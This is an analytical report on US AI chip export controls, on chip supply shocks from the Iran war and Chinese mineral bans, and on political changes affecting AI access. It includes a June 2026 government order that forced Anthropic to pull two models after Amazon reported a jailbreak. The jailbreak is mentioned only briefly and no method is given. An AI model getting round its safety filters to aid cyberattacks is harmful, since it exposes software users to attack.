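Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved exports of 879,868 advanced AI chips, some made by AMD, to Chinese companies. The figure comes from records that the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released, as reported in RadarOnline's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026). RadarOnline is mainly a celebrity-news site, so the figure needs checking against the records.

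Nvidia said in August that its revenue from chip sales to Chinese data centres was near zero, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China. On 17 November, it told investors that it had stopped shipping them and was not counting on any more sales.

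Beijing was responsible for much of this gap. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but the Chinese government restricted H200 imports to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cites Reuters reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 of the chips.

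If all ten approved buyers had received 10,000 chips each, the total would have been 100,000, or 11% of the number the Commerce Department approved. Nvidia's $2.4 billion in revenue would then come to $24,000 a chip, which is a plausible price. The estimate is rough, because the revenue includes other products and buyers may have received chips at other times. Still, a forecaster who assumed that every approved chip was running in China would have overestimated the number by several hundred thousand.

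Beijing's restrictions also hurt China. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* notes that Chinese companies wanted the H200s because their demand for computing power was growing. The Chinese government accepted a shortage in the short term to give domestic chipmakers customers. The American permission may have strengthened that motive, since large imports of H200s would have taken those customers away.

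Nvidia did not explain why it stopped shipping. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said that China had largely refused deliveries even before the halt, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). The company was also under heavy political pressure in Washington that week. Either China's refusals or that pressure could have been enough to cause the halt.

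### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. As the United States tightened its controls on sales to China, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips. According to the National Law Review, much of this growth came from data centres that sold computing power to Chinese customers, and some of the rest probably came from smuggling. The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited the trade, but it was withdrawn, and nothing replaced it for eighteen months.

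BIS dated its announcement of the replacement rule 15 November 2026, the government put the text on public display on the 16th, and Reuters reported it as a step taken on the 17th. The rule took effect on 19 November, when the Federal Register published it. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

The rule requires a licence for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, whatever the chips are for. Shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence unless they involve only companies that the US government has approved in advance (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser (A&O Shearman, *BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026). The Commerce Department has also threatened import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, according to The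 Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

The exemption for American companies in the five countries lets firms such as Microsoft and Google keep building in Malaysia while local competitors wait for licences.

The other main part covers renting to companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. It applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States, and American companies have no exemption from this part. The threshold is 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s or H200s. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice that amount without a licence as a small order.

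Suppose a Malaysian company has 10,000 H200s and rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese laboratory. Its suppliers now need a licence to send it more chips for the data centre that houses the rented ones. Splitting the rented chips equally between two sites doesn't avoid this if the sites share work over a network, because BIS adds their computing power together. The licence requirement also applies if the company rents the chips to a Singaporean firm that trains models for a Chinese customer.

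The supplier also has to find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the Chinese customers. A data centre that later starts renting more than the limit to Chinese firms needs permission for the chips it already has, even if another company imported them.

Data centres that were already providing large amounts of computing power to Chinese firms have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale points out that BIS doesn't say which existing ban such a licence would lift. A data centre therefore can't know exactly what would happen if it didn't apply.

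One exception covers systems that only rank or recommend products and content, as long as the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. Under this exception, a Chinese video app can still rent chips in Singapore to choose which clip to show next, but not to generate videos.

BIS's claim that its October 2023 rule already covered rented chips may cause companies more trouble than the new limit. The claim applies to foreign data centres where a Chinese company used more than half of the computing power. In the example, the Malaysian company rents out only 10% of its chips, so it might have been safe. If it had rented out 60% in 2024, BIS would now consider the original export a violation. BIS advises such companies to report themselves.

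The legal basis is also uncertain. Congress has not passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill BIS had supported that would have given the agency authority over remote computing. WilmerHale therefore questions whether BIS can impose everything in the rule. BIS tries to reduce the problem by regulating the chips, which it clearly can control, according to how their owner uses them.

The rule also makes it harder for chip factories to overcome the January 2025 presumption, depending on where the chip's designer is based. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for designers in some countries, notably Israel, unless BIS has already approved them. An Israeli start-up with no Chinese customers could therefore lose access to TSMC under a rule that BIS presented as a measure against remote access.

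Estimates of the rule's effect on sales differ widely. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that it might reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. Nvidia had said in July that such a proposal could have "a material impact on our business", but in November it expected no effect on total revenue. It has a backlog of orders for its newest chips, so it could sell any chips not sold in Southeast Asia to other buyers. The bank and the company may therefore disagree only about how easily other buyers would replace the lost orders.

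### Megaspeed and the dispute between departments

Megaspeed is a Singapore-based company that operates data centres in Southeast Asia and was a major Nvidia customer. In 2024, the Commerce Department began investigating whether Megaspeed was sending restricted chips to China. Officials requested sales records from Nvidia, inspected a site and interviewed people. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, but the government took another seventeen months to restrict the company. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

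On 29 October 2026, The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had linked a former Megaspeed executive to Chinese intelligence, a link Beijing denies. Nvidia's board began investigating reports that a foreign intelligence service had targeted its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang resigned on 12 November, and BIS issued the remote-access rule four days later, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) and the law firms' accounts of the rule.

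On 23 November, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six affiliates to the Entity List (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*). Nvidia's board reinstated Huang the same day, after Trump spoke to its members and gave them assurances about national security. Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed, so the listing probably had little effect on Megaspeed's direct supply from Nvidia, but it extended the restriction to every other American supplier.

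The delay led to a public argument inside the administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that other departments had wanted to list Megaspeed for months, "but Commerce has the pen", according to CBS News' *Trump administration adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist after Jensen Huang scandal*. The Commerce and Justice departments defended their record, pointing to steps they had taken since 2024.

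BIS normally writes export rules itself. It said this one was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy in the White House. WilmerHale reads that wording as a sign of how divided the departments were over whether to issue the rule.

The scandal probably affected the rule's date and which department prevailed, but it can't explain the whole rule. The text is 132 pages long, companies had been expecting some version of it, and BIS had been asking for authority over remote computing for some time. Nobody outside the administration knows whether, without the scandal, the same measures would have come out a few months later or stayed in draft because Commerce objected.

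### Bills in Congress

Congress may soon limit how freely the administration can change these rules. In early December 2026, members of both parties were promoting four bills:

- The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to export rules. Its sponsors are Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican.
- The Chip Security Act would make chipmakers track the location of advanced AI chips and report suspected smuggling.
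- The Match Act would press allies such as Japan and the Netherlands to stop selling and servicing advanced chipmaking equipment in China.
- The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department the authority over rented computing power that BIS has already begun to use.

Supporters want to attach them to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual military spending bill. According to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), the House had passed its version and a Senate committee had approved another by mid-October, before the Megaspeed reports. Accounts of what the Senate version contains don't quite agree. RadarOnline reported in November that it included the AI Overwatch Act, while The Standard described supporters as still trying to attach the proposals in early December.

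Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants the military funding. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures pass as high as 65% in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) on 3 December, the day Huang was due to appear before the Senate Banking Committee. That is an upper estimate from an advocate, and it isn't tied to particular measures. Any bill not passed by early January lapses with the outgoing Congress, and its sponsors would have to start again in one that Democrats control.

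Nvidia has already changed its position. On 30 November, it said it would require certain foreign cloud companies to use its chip-tracking technology and signalled that it was open to government limits on exports to American adversaries. Chip tracking may therefore spread even if the Chip Security Act fails.

### What an observer could have predicted

A forecaster who always predicted that the next change would tighten the rules would have been right eight times out of twelve, including all five times under Biden but only three out of seven under Trump. Predicting that each change under Trump would reverse the direction of the one before would have worked four times out of seven, little better than chance. Twelve changes are too few to test either method properly, and grouping the decisions differently would change the count. This exercise also tests only the direction of a change, which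 is easier to predict than its date.

The party in power explains part of the record. In late 2024 it was reasonable to expect that a Republican president would drop a worldwide licensing scheme that American companies strongly opposed. But the same president then restricted the H20, which Biden had not restricted, and later approved exports of the far stronger H200. Party explains even less in Congress, where Republicans and Democrats are sponsoring the same restrictions.

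Summits with China were not a reliable sign that chip rules would loosen. After Trump met President Xi Jinping at the end of October 2025, BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule and Trump approved the H200, but the B30A was refused within days of the same meeting. In November 2026, BIS tightened controls by issuing its remote-access rule three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen. The rule took effect on the day of the planned meeting, and China's Ministry of Commerce promised countermeasures without naming any. BIS also extended the suspension of the Affiliates Rule that month, so a forecast based only on whether relations with China were improving would have got one of the two decisions wrong.

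Lobbying is a better guide to which rules the administration will loosen. Companies fought the AI Diffusion Rule, and Huang spent months arguing for H200 sales, saying that keeping American chips out of China would help Chinese competitors. Officials later used a similar argument to defend the policy. But Huang also wanted Blackwell sales and did not get them. His influence is also hard to separate from that of the talks with Xi, since both favoured the same decision at the same time.

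Nobody could have predicted the Nvidia scandal by studying trade policy. But someone who knew that Treasury wanted stricter rules and that Commerce was holding them back could have predicted what would happen if Commerce came under attack. A company could therefore have prepared for the rule without knowing what would trigger it.

The content of new restrictions was easier to forecast than their timing. The October 2023 rule covered the H800, which Nvidia had openly designed to fit the first limits. The foundry rule followed reports that Huawei had obtained chips from TSMC through another company, and the November 2026 rule covered renting, which had been growing for years. An observer who listed the known ways around the controls would have had a good idea of what BIS would restrict next. But BIS took a year to restrict the H800, and about three years to restrict renting after leaving the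 question open in October 2023.

Since October 2022, neither the Biden nor the Trump administration has allowed Nvidia to sell China its best AI chip. Trump's most permissive decision covered a chip that was a generation behind at the time and is now two behind. This limit was the safest part of the policy for planners to forecast, because it held throughout these four years while the rules for older chips changed every few months.

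## Case record: war, blockade and Chinese controls on materials

The Commerce Department can reverse an export rule with an announcement, but a shortage that starts with a missile strike lasts until engineers repair the plant and ships can sail safely, and nobody can set a date for either.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Within days, the fighting cut off about a third of the world's supply of helium, which chip factories need. The United States and Iran signed a ceasefire memorandum in June, but American forces resumed large-scale strikes on 8 July, according to Soha's *Xuất khẩu LNG của Qatar đạt mức cao nhất* (2026), a Vietnamese summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The war was still going on in late November.

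### How the war cut off helium

Some natural gas deposits contain helium. Qatar separates the helium while preparing the gas for export as liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas cooled to a liquid so that ships can carry it. When gas processing stops, helium production stops too, no matter how high the helium price rises.

Qatar produced about 63 million of the world's roughly 190 million cubic metres of helium in 2025. The United States produced 81 million, and Russia, in third place, only 18 million, according to Business Today's *China's helium export ban rattles semiconductor supply chain*. Most of Qatar's helium comes from one industrial complex, Ras Laffan, which shut down on 2 March after Iranian drone strikes. Two days later the state company QatarEnergy declared force majeure, which frees a supplier from its contracts when events outside its control prevent delivery, according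 to Tom's Hardware's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock*.

Missiles hit the complex later in March. Qatar said the damage would reduce its yearly helium exports by 14% and could take up to five years to repair, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran War Chokes Off Helium Supply Critical for AI*. The reduction is about 9 million cubic metres a year, or less than 5% of world output. The rest of the loss came from the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, through which nearly all of Qatar's helium leaves the Persian Gulf.

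Spare helium capacity could have covered the loss from physical damage alone. Algérie360's *Recomposition du marché mondial de l'hélium* cites an estimate that producers had been able to make 206.7 million cubic metres a year since early 2024, while demand was 175.6 million. That surplus was more than three times the capacity lost to lasting damage. But without any Qatari helium, the remaining producers would have fallen about 18% short of demand even at full capacity.

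The war also trapped hundreds of helium containers, which cost around $1 million each, in the Middle East. Helium travels as an extremely cold liquid that slowly warms and turns into gas, so most containers can hold it for only 35 to 48 days before too much escapes. Phil Kornbluth, a helium consultant, warned in early March that if the outage lasted more than about two weeks, distributors might spend months moving equipment and approving new suppliers, even if Qatar restarted in the meantime.

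Helium spot prices, which buyers pay for immediate delivery, more than doubled in March. By October they had tripled, according to a former gas-company executive quoted in CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think*. Prices rose less under long-term contracts, which most customers use. DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026) reports that Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest industrial gas supplier, announced an average increase of more than 30% from July.

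However, a contract did not guarantee the usual amount of helium. The American supplier Airgas told one customer in March that it would meet at most half of the customer's normal monthly demand, and added a surcharge. A University of Chicago laboratory that needs liquid helium for its research magnets was offered half of what it had used the previous year, according to CBS News' *Helium in short supply as Iran war continues*.

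The helium supply then shrank further when China temporarily banned exports in the summer and Russia restricted its own. Ukrainian attacks on Russian energy plants also reduced it (Krugel, 2026, *Helium demand balloons as Mideast supplies deflate*).

### Warnings and recorded losses

Early reports warned that the helium shortage could disrupt production. In March, Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* reported that chip factories were weeks away from feeling the effects. The factories use helium to cool silicon wafers and find leaks in vacuum chambers, among other things, and have no good substitute. Cameron Johnson, a supply-chain consultant, said companies might slow production or eventually stop it, according to Reuters' *Helium Shortage Has Started Impacting Tech Supply Chains, Execs Say* (2026).

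South Korea and Taiwan, which make most of the world's AI chips and their memory, were badly exposed because they relied on Qatar for helium. South Korea bought 64.7% of its imported helium from Qatar in 2025. Hsiao (2026), in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, reports that Taiwan bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases, the group that includes helium, from Qatar that year, up from 46% four years earlier.

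SK Hynix said in March that there was "almost no chance" the shortage would affect it. In April, TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said the company had several suppliers and a safety stock and expected no near-term impact, according to AFP's *TSMC says war not expected to impact material supply in 'near term'* (2026). Companies have a reason to reassure investors, so these statements were weak evidence at the time.

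TSMC's later results support its statement. Its sales reached a record $46.72 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 41.2% from a year earlier and above its own forecast, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high*. In October it raised its forecast of 2026 sales growth from slightly more than 40% to 44%, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports. Huang had also warned that more expensive gases and chemicals might reduce profits. But TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose to 66.4% in the third quarter from 59.5% a year earlier.

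South Korea's sales figures are harder to interpret because they reflect prices as well as output. The value of its chip exports in October was 259% higher than a year earlier, or about 3.6 times as large, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea exports extend robust growth on AI-fuelled chip boom* (2026). Samsung's memory chips sold for about 3.7 times the previous year's average price in the first nine months of 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix face AI memory doubts despite record profits*. The periods and products differ, but higher prices could explain nearly all of the increase, so the value of exports could have risen sharply without factories making more chips.

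Official production figures avoid the price problem, and they include two sharp drops. South Korean chip output fell 10% in May 2026, and it fell 7.4% in October, according to The Korea Times' *Industrial output, retail sales, facility investment fall in October triple whammy* (2026). Someone looking for damage from the helium shortage might point to these months, but the government gave other reasons:

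- For May, officials cited lower shipments of memory chips, which they put down to a comparison with an unusually strong earlier period and to "volume adjustments" (KBS World's *Industrial Output Drops for 2nd Straight Month in May*).
- For October, they cited lower production of DRAM, the main type of working memory in computers, and a strong September (UA.News' *Production, sales and investment fall in South Korea*).

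South Korea's monthly chip output also swings widely without a war. Jung (2025) reported at the time, in *Korea's industrial output declines in October as chipmaking, construction slide*, that it fell 26.5% in October 2025. A helium shortage that cut the country's output by 2% or 3% would not show up in such figures. A large loss is unlikely, though, because Korea JoongAng Daily reported in November that Samsung's and SK Hynix's production lines were running without interruption.

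The clearest reports of harm come from smaller companies. The China sales head of VAT, a Swiss maker of components for the semiconductor industry, said in March that tight helium supply was already affecting production there, but didn't say by how much. Polar Semiconductor, a chipmaker in Minnesota, said one of its three helium suppliers had limited deliveries. Sophia Hayes, a chemistry professor quoted in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026), had heard of no plant closures by early November, although monitoring the industry isn't her job.

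Chipmakers probably did well because they could take helium from other users. Estimates of chipmakers' share of world demand range from 10–15% to 20%. After losing a third of its supply, the world still had more than three times as much helium as chip factories needed. Helium is also a small part of the cost of making a chip, so a chipmaker can pay triple the price more easily than a university can. One consultant predicted in March that gas suppliers would give chipmakers and hospitals priority and that helium for party balloons would be cut first.

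Much of the replacement came from the United States, whose helium exports rose 70% after the war began. By July it was the leading source of helium and other noble gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). The higher exports may not last, because some suppliers are drawing on reserves in underground salt caverns. The US government sold its own helium reserve in 2024 and added helium to its list of critical materials in October 2026 (Euronews, 2026, *US designates helium as critical amid European supply squeeze*).

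Chipmakers will also need more helium. Danish Faruqui, a chip-industry consultant quoted by Business Today, estimates that a wafer took 8 to 10 litres of liquid helium on the 45-nanometre process of the late 2000s and takes about 240 litres on today's 2-nanometre process. As chipmakers use more of the world's helium, less will remain that could be diverted to them from other users.

### Gas for power stations

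Taiwan generates nearly half its electricity from gas, imports almost all of that gas as LNG and can store only enough for a couple of weeks. Qatar has about a fifth of the world's LNG capacity. In the first six months of the war it exported 18 cargoes, down from 509 in the same period a year earlier, according to Business Today's *LNG traffic through Hormuz returns, but remains 80% below pre war levels* (2026).

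In April, TSMC said that the Taiwanese authorities had secured enough LNG to last until at least May and were looking for more (Avcıoğlu 2026, *TSMC no prevé que la guerra en Oriente Medio interrumpa el suministro*). TSMC's record third quarter makes it very unlikely that its factories have had a serious power shortage since then.

Replacement gas was expensive, and there was not enough for everyone. Asian and European LNG prices had nearly tripled from their pre-war level by late September, according to The Jakarta Post's *Middle East LNG industry remains hostage of Iran war* (2026). American exports were on course to rise 14% in 2026, or about 15 million tonnes, far less than the nearly 80 million tonnes Qatar can normally produce in a year. The Italian company Edison had missed 35 Qatari cargoes by October and replaced 23 of them, mostly with American gas. Some buyers in Pakistan and Bangladesh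 were told to expect no deliveries through November. Taiwan probably maintained its electricity supply partly by paying more for gas than poorer countries could.

Qatar could resume most of its exports quickly. Twelve of its 14 LNG production lines are undamaged, and a person familiar with QatarEnergy's plans said in June that they could reach full output within a month, according to Reuters' *QatarEnergy Ready to Restart LNG Output, Reach Current Capacity in One Month* (2026). The two damaged lines, which account for 17% of the country's capacity, will take three to five years to repair. EnterpriseAM's *QatarEnergy is lining up new LNG capacity and a dozen empty carriers* (2026) reports that QatarEnergy's first new line was due to be ready in November, with production expected in early 2027.

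Some exports have resumed without a reopening of the strait. The National's *Qatar LNG exports hit highest level since war began* (2026) gives a projection of 3.3 million tonnes for November, about half the pre-war level. Most of the tankers switch off their tracking signals to avoid attack, which makes the trade hard to follow. In mid-October, the data company Kpler expected Qatar to export 0.6 million tonnes that month. It later counted 35 loadings, or about 2.7 million tonnes if the cargoes were as large as September's. Some of the loaded ships may not have left the Gulf, but a forecaster who relied on the mid-October estimate would probably have missed much of the recovery.

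Helium travels in its own containers, which also have to get through the strait, so more LNG does not necessarily mean more helium for chipmakers.

### Data centres in the Gulf

The war also damaged computing equipment directly. In early March, Amazon reported that drones had struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that another strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. It advised customers to move their work to other regions.

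Damage to a data centre reduces compute immediately, while a helium shortage would reduce the supply of new chips and leave existing ones running. But customers can move software to another country much faster than anyone can move a gas plant, if that country has spare capacity and the law allows it. Companies train most frontier models in the United States, so the strikes probably affected access to cloud services in the Gulf much more than the speed of AI development. The strikes also give companies a reason to reconsider putting large AI data centres within range of Iranian drones.

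### Neon in 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine caused a similar scare over neon, which chipmakers use in the lasers of deep ultraviolet lithography machines. When Ukrainian production halted, the world lost about half of its supply of chip-grade neon, a larger share than Qatar provides of the world's helium. Chip factories kept running because they had stocks, and some had already looked for other suppliers after neon prices jumped during Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014.

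Neon is also easier to replace than helium because ordinary air contains it. Large air-separation plants, such as those at steelworks, can capture it with the right equipment. The shortage prompted South Korea to find more suppliers and produce the gas at home, and by October 2022 SK Hynix was buying about 40% of its neon from domestic producers. The industry therefore recovered without waiting for the Ukrainian plants to reopen.

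A country can't produce helium at home unless it has suitable gas fields. Buying from more countries would have reduced the risk, but Taiwan became much more dependent on Qatar during the same years.

### Chinese controls on minerals

China can use export controls to cut off materials without physical damage. In 2023 it began to require export licences for gallium and germanium, according to Diario Libre's *China suspende hasta enero los controles a la exportación de minerales estratégicos* (2026), and it later added antimony. Manufacturers use gallium in some power and radio chips and germanium in fibre-optic cables, so data centres contain both, even though their AI processors are mostly silicon.

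In December 2024, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for the Biden administration's third round of chip controls. It also tightened checks on graphite and barred sales to American military users of any "dual-use" goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses. According to Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025), the ban caused shortages in the United States, and some companies rerouted shipments through third countries.

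The ban had a limited effect on AI chips because of where companies make them. It covered shipments to the United States, but factories in Taiwan and South Korea could still apply for licences. An American maker of optical parts was therefore more exposed than TSMC.

China's controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets and many electronic parts, had a wider reach. China restricted seven of them in April 2025, after President Trump announced worldwide tariffs. On 9 October 2025 it announced controls on more rare earths and on battery materials. It also claimed authority over some goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese rare earths, much as the United States does under its foreign direct product rule. The Chinese rule could have affected chipmaking equipment from countries that had no dispute with China.

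Most of the October controls never took effect, so they mattered mainly as a threat. Trump and Xi reached a truce at the end of that month, and China suspended the controls on 7 November. Two days later it suspended the mineral ban until 27 November 2026 (The Business Times, *China suspends ban on exports of gallium, germanium, antimony to US*, 2025). The United States also made concessions, including on the Affiliates Rule.

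On 24 November 2026, three days before the suspension was due to expire, China extended it to 27 January 2027. China had earlier said that Washington's remote-access rule violated an understanding between the two presidents, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). A Chinese trade researcher called the extension a sign of goodwill in *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), published by the state newspaper Global Times. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington research organisation, pointed out in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that exporters still need licences and that the ban on sales to the American military remains in force.

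Both readings can be right, since a two-month extension allows exports to continue while leaving China able to reimpose the ban. The wider trade truce and the pause on the October 2025 rare-earth controls expire sooner, on 10 January. The day after China's announcement, Washington announced plans for new tariffs on several trading partners, including 20% on China. Xi was expected to meet Trump again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. As of 4 December, the suspension of the ban has less than eight weeks left, and Beijing could end it earlier, so American buyers of gallium have good reason to stock up.

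If the ban returned, gallium would be the hardest of the three to replace, because China makes nearly all of it. China mines only 36% of the world's antimony, according to US government estimates cited by The Straits Times. An American company could look for antimony mined elsewhere, but for gallium it would depend on stocks, recycling or a third country willing to resell Chinese metal.

### Stocks, substitutes and time to restart

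A shortage reduces chip production only if stocks run out before other supplies arrive. How long a stock lasts depends on how much of the usual supply has stopped. A company that holds five months' worth of helium and loses half its deliveries can continue for ten months.

At the end of March, Samsung and SK Hynix had enough helium for four to six months, according to a source at a Samsung supplier cited in CNews' *Гиганты микроэлектроники* (2026), a Russian summary of Reuters' reporting. If they had lost the 64.7% of its helium that South Korea bought from Qatar and received the rest as usual, those stocks would have lasted until some time between early October and early January. Production in autumn 2026 is therefore only a partial test of how well they can manage without Qatari helium. The stock estimate is also uncertain, because a researcher quoted by Krugel said in August that big chipmakers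 in Taiwan and South Korea tend not to keep much in reserve.

By the same calculation, electricity was the more urgent danger. A country that stores two weeks' worth of gas and loses a third of its deliveries has six weeks to find more. Taiwan had less time to replace its gas than South Korean chipmakers had to replace their helium, though helium got more attention as a threat to chips.

How long supply takes to resume depends on what stopped it. Beijing can lift or reimpose a mineral ban in a day, so buyers have reason to keep paying for alternatives. Qatar's undamaged plants need only a few weeks to restart, but nobody knows when they can begin. Engineers can at least estimate when the damaged lines will return, so customers can plan for that date.

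In all these cases the chip factories survived, and their owners could usually get what they needed by paying more. A war over Taiwan could stop the factories, and buyers would not be able to get the same chips elsewhere quickly at any price.

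## Case record: changes of government and rules on access to AI models

An election is easier to prepare for than a war, because its date is known in advance and the candidates usually say what they want. Its effect on AI is harder to measure, because a new government may cancel a programme that had barely begun, keep another under a new name, or promise a law that takes years to pass. It helps to compare what companies and researchers could actually do before and after the election.

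### A new president in January 2025

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, so a successor can cancel it with a signature. Biden's order, from October 2023, told companies training the largest models to report their plans and safety-test results to the government. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 to require these reports regularly, but had not finalized it when Biden left office.

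The order had never limited the size of a model or required permission to release one, so revoking it didn't allow companies to train or sell anything they couldn't already.

Much of Biden's policy survived. The chip controls rest on an act of Congress, and Trump's officials continued to use them. The administration also kept the small Commerce Department centre that Biden had set up to test AI models, but changed its name twice. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart.

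The centre has weakened, but not right after the change of president. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. In July the centre was still publishing work, including a joint test with Britain's AI Security Institute of how well Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, could carry out cyberattacks, as Woodward and Rogoyski describe. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre's reports had stopped. Two former officials told Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political interference with the findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money.

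### A cancelled supercomputer in Edinburgh

In October 2023, Britain's Conservative government chose Edinburgh as the site of an exascale supercomputer, a machine that can do a billion billion calculations per second. Labour won the election of July 2024, and in August it cancelled the £800 million promised for the machine, along with £500 million for a national pool of AI computing for researchers. Ministers said the Conservatives had never budgeted the money. The University of Edinburgh had already spent £31 million on a building to house the computer.

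In June 2025 the same Labour government promised up to £750 million for a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh. This restored nearly all of the site's cancelled funding, and the main effect of the cancellation was a delay of at least ten months. A forecaster who took the cancellation as Labour's lasting view of public computing would have been wrong within a year.

Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that was already under construction, kept its funding and opened fully in July 2025. An election is probably less likely to end funding that a government has begun to spend than funding it has only promised, though two British supercomputers are weak evidence for that.

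The cancellation affected which university researchers could use large computers in Britain. It could hardly have changed the speed of AI development worldwide, because the £800 million involved is less than 1% of what private investors put into American AI in 2025.

### The order of 12 June 2026

The largest government intervention in access to AI models came 17 months after the last change of president, from an administration that had promised to leave AI companies alone. The administration had dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled exports of chips and some models, in May 2025. WilmerHale warned at the time in *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) that it was too soon to rule out stricter measures.

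Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5, for the general public, had filters that blocked requests for help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing, for finding and fixing weaknesses in software. Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

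Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning. It isn't clear whether Amazon had tested the model on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback.

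On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m. they gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down, citing a national security threat without explaining it, according to an Anthropic source. In a letter that followed at 5:21 p.m., the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* reports that the requirement applied "until further notice".

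The order didn't forbid Americans from using the models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The general public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | American organisations on an approved list |
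| 1 July | The general public worldwide | Approved American organisations, with talks under way on adding others |

Reports usually give the interruption as 18 days, counted from the order to its withdrawal on 30 June. The public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, after nearly three weeks without it. The model had been available for about three days before the order.

Users in allied countries had no special protection. The European Union had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos, received an offer in early June and lost it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses in allied countries had no contractual remedy. Customers could still use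 Anthropic's older models, so most of them lost the best tool but still had a weaker one.

### The legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department regularly sends such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letters usually cover particular buyers, but this one covered every foreign national in the world.

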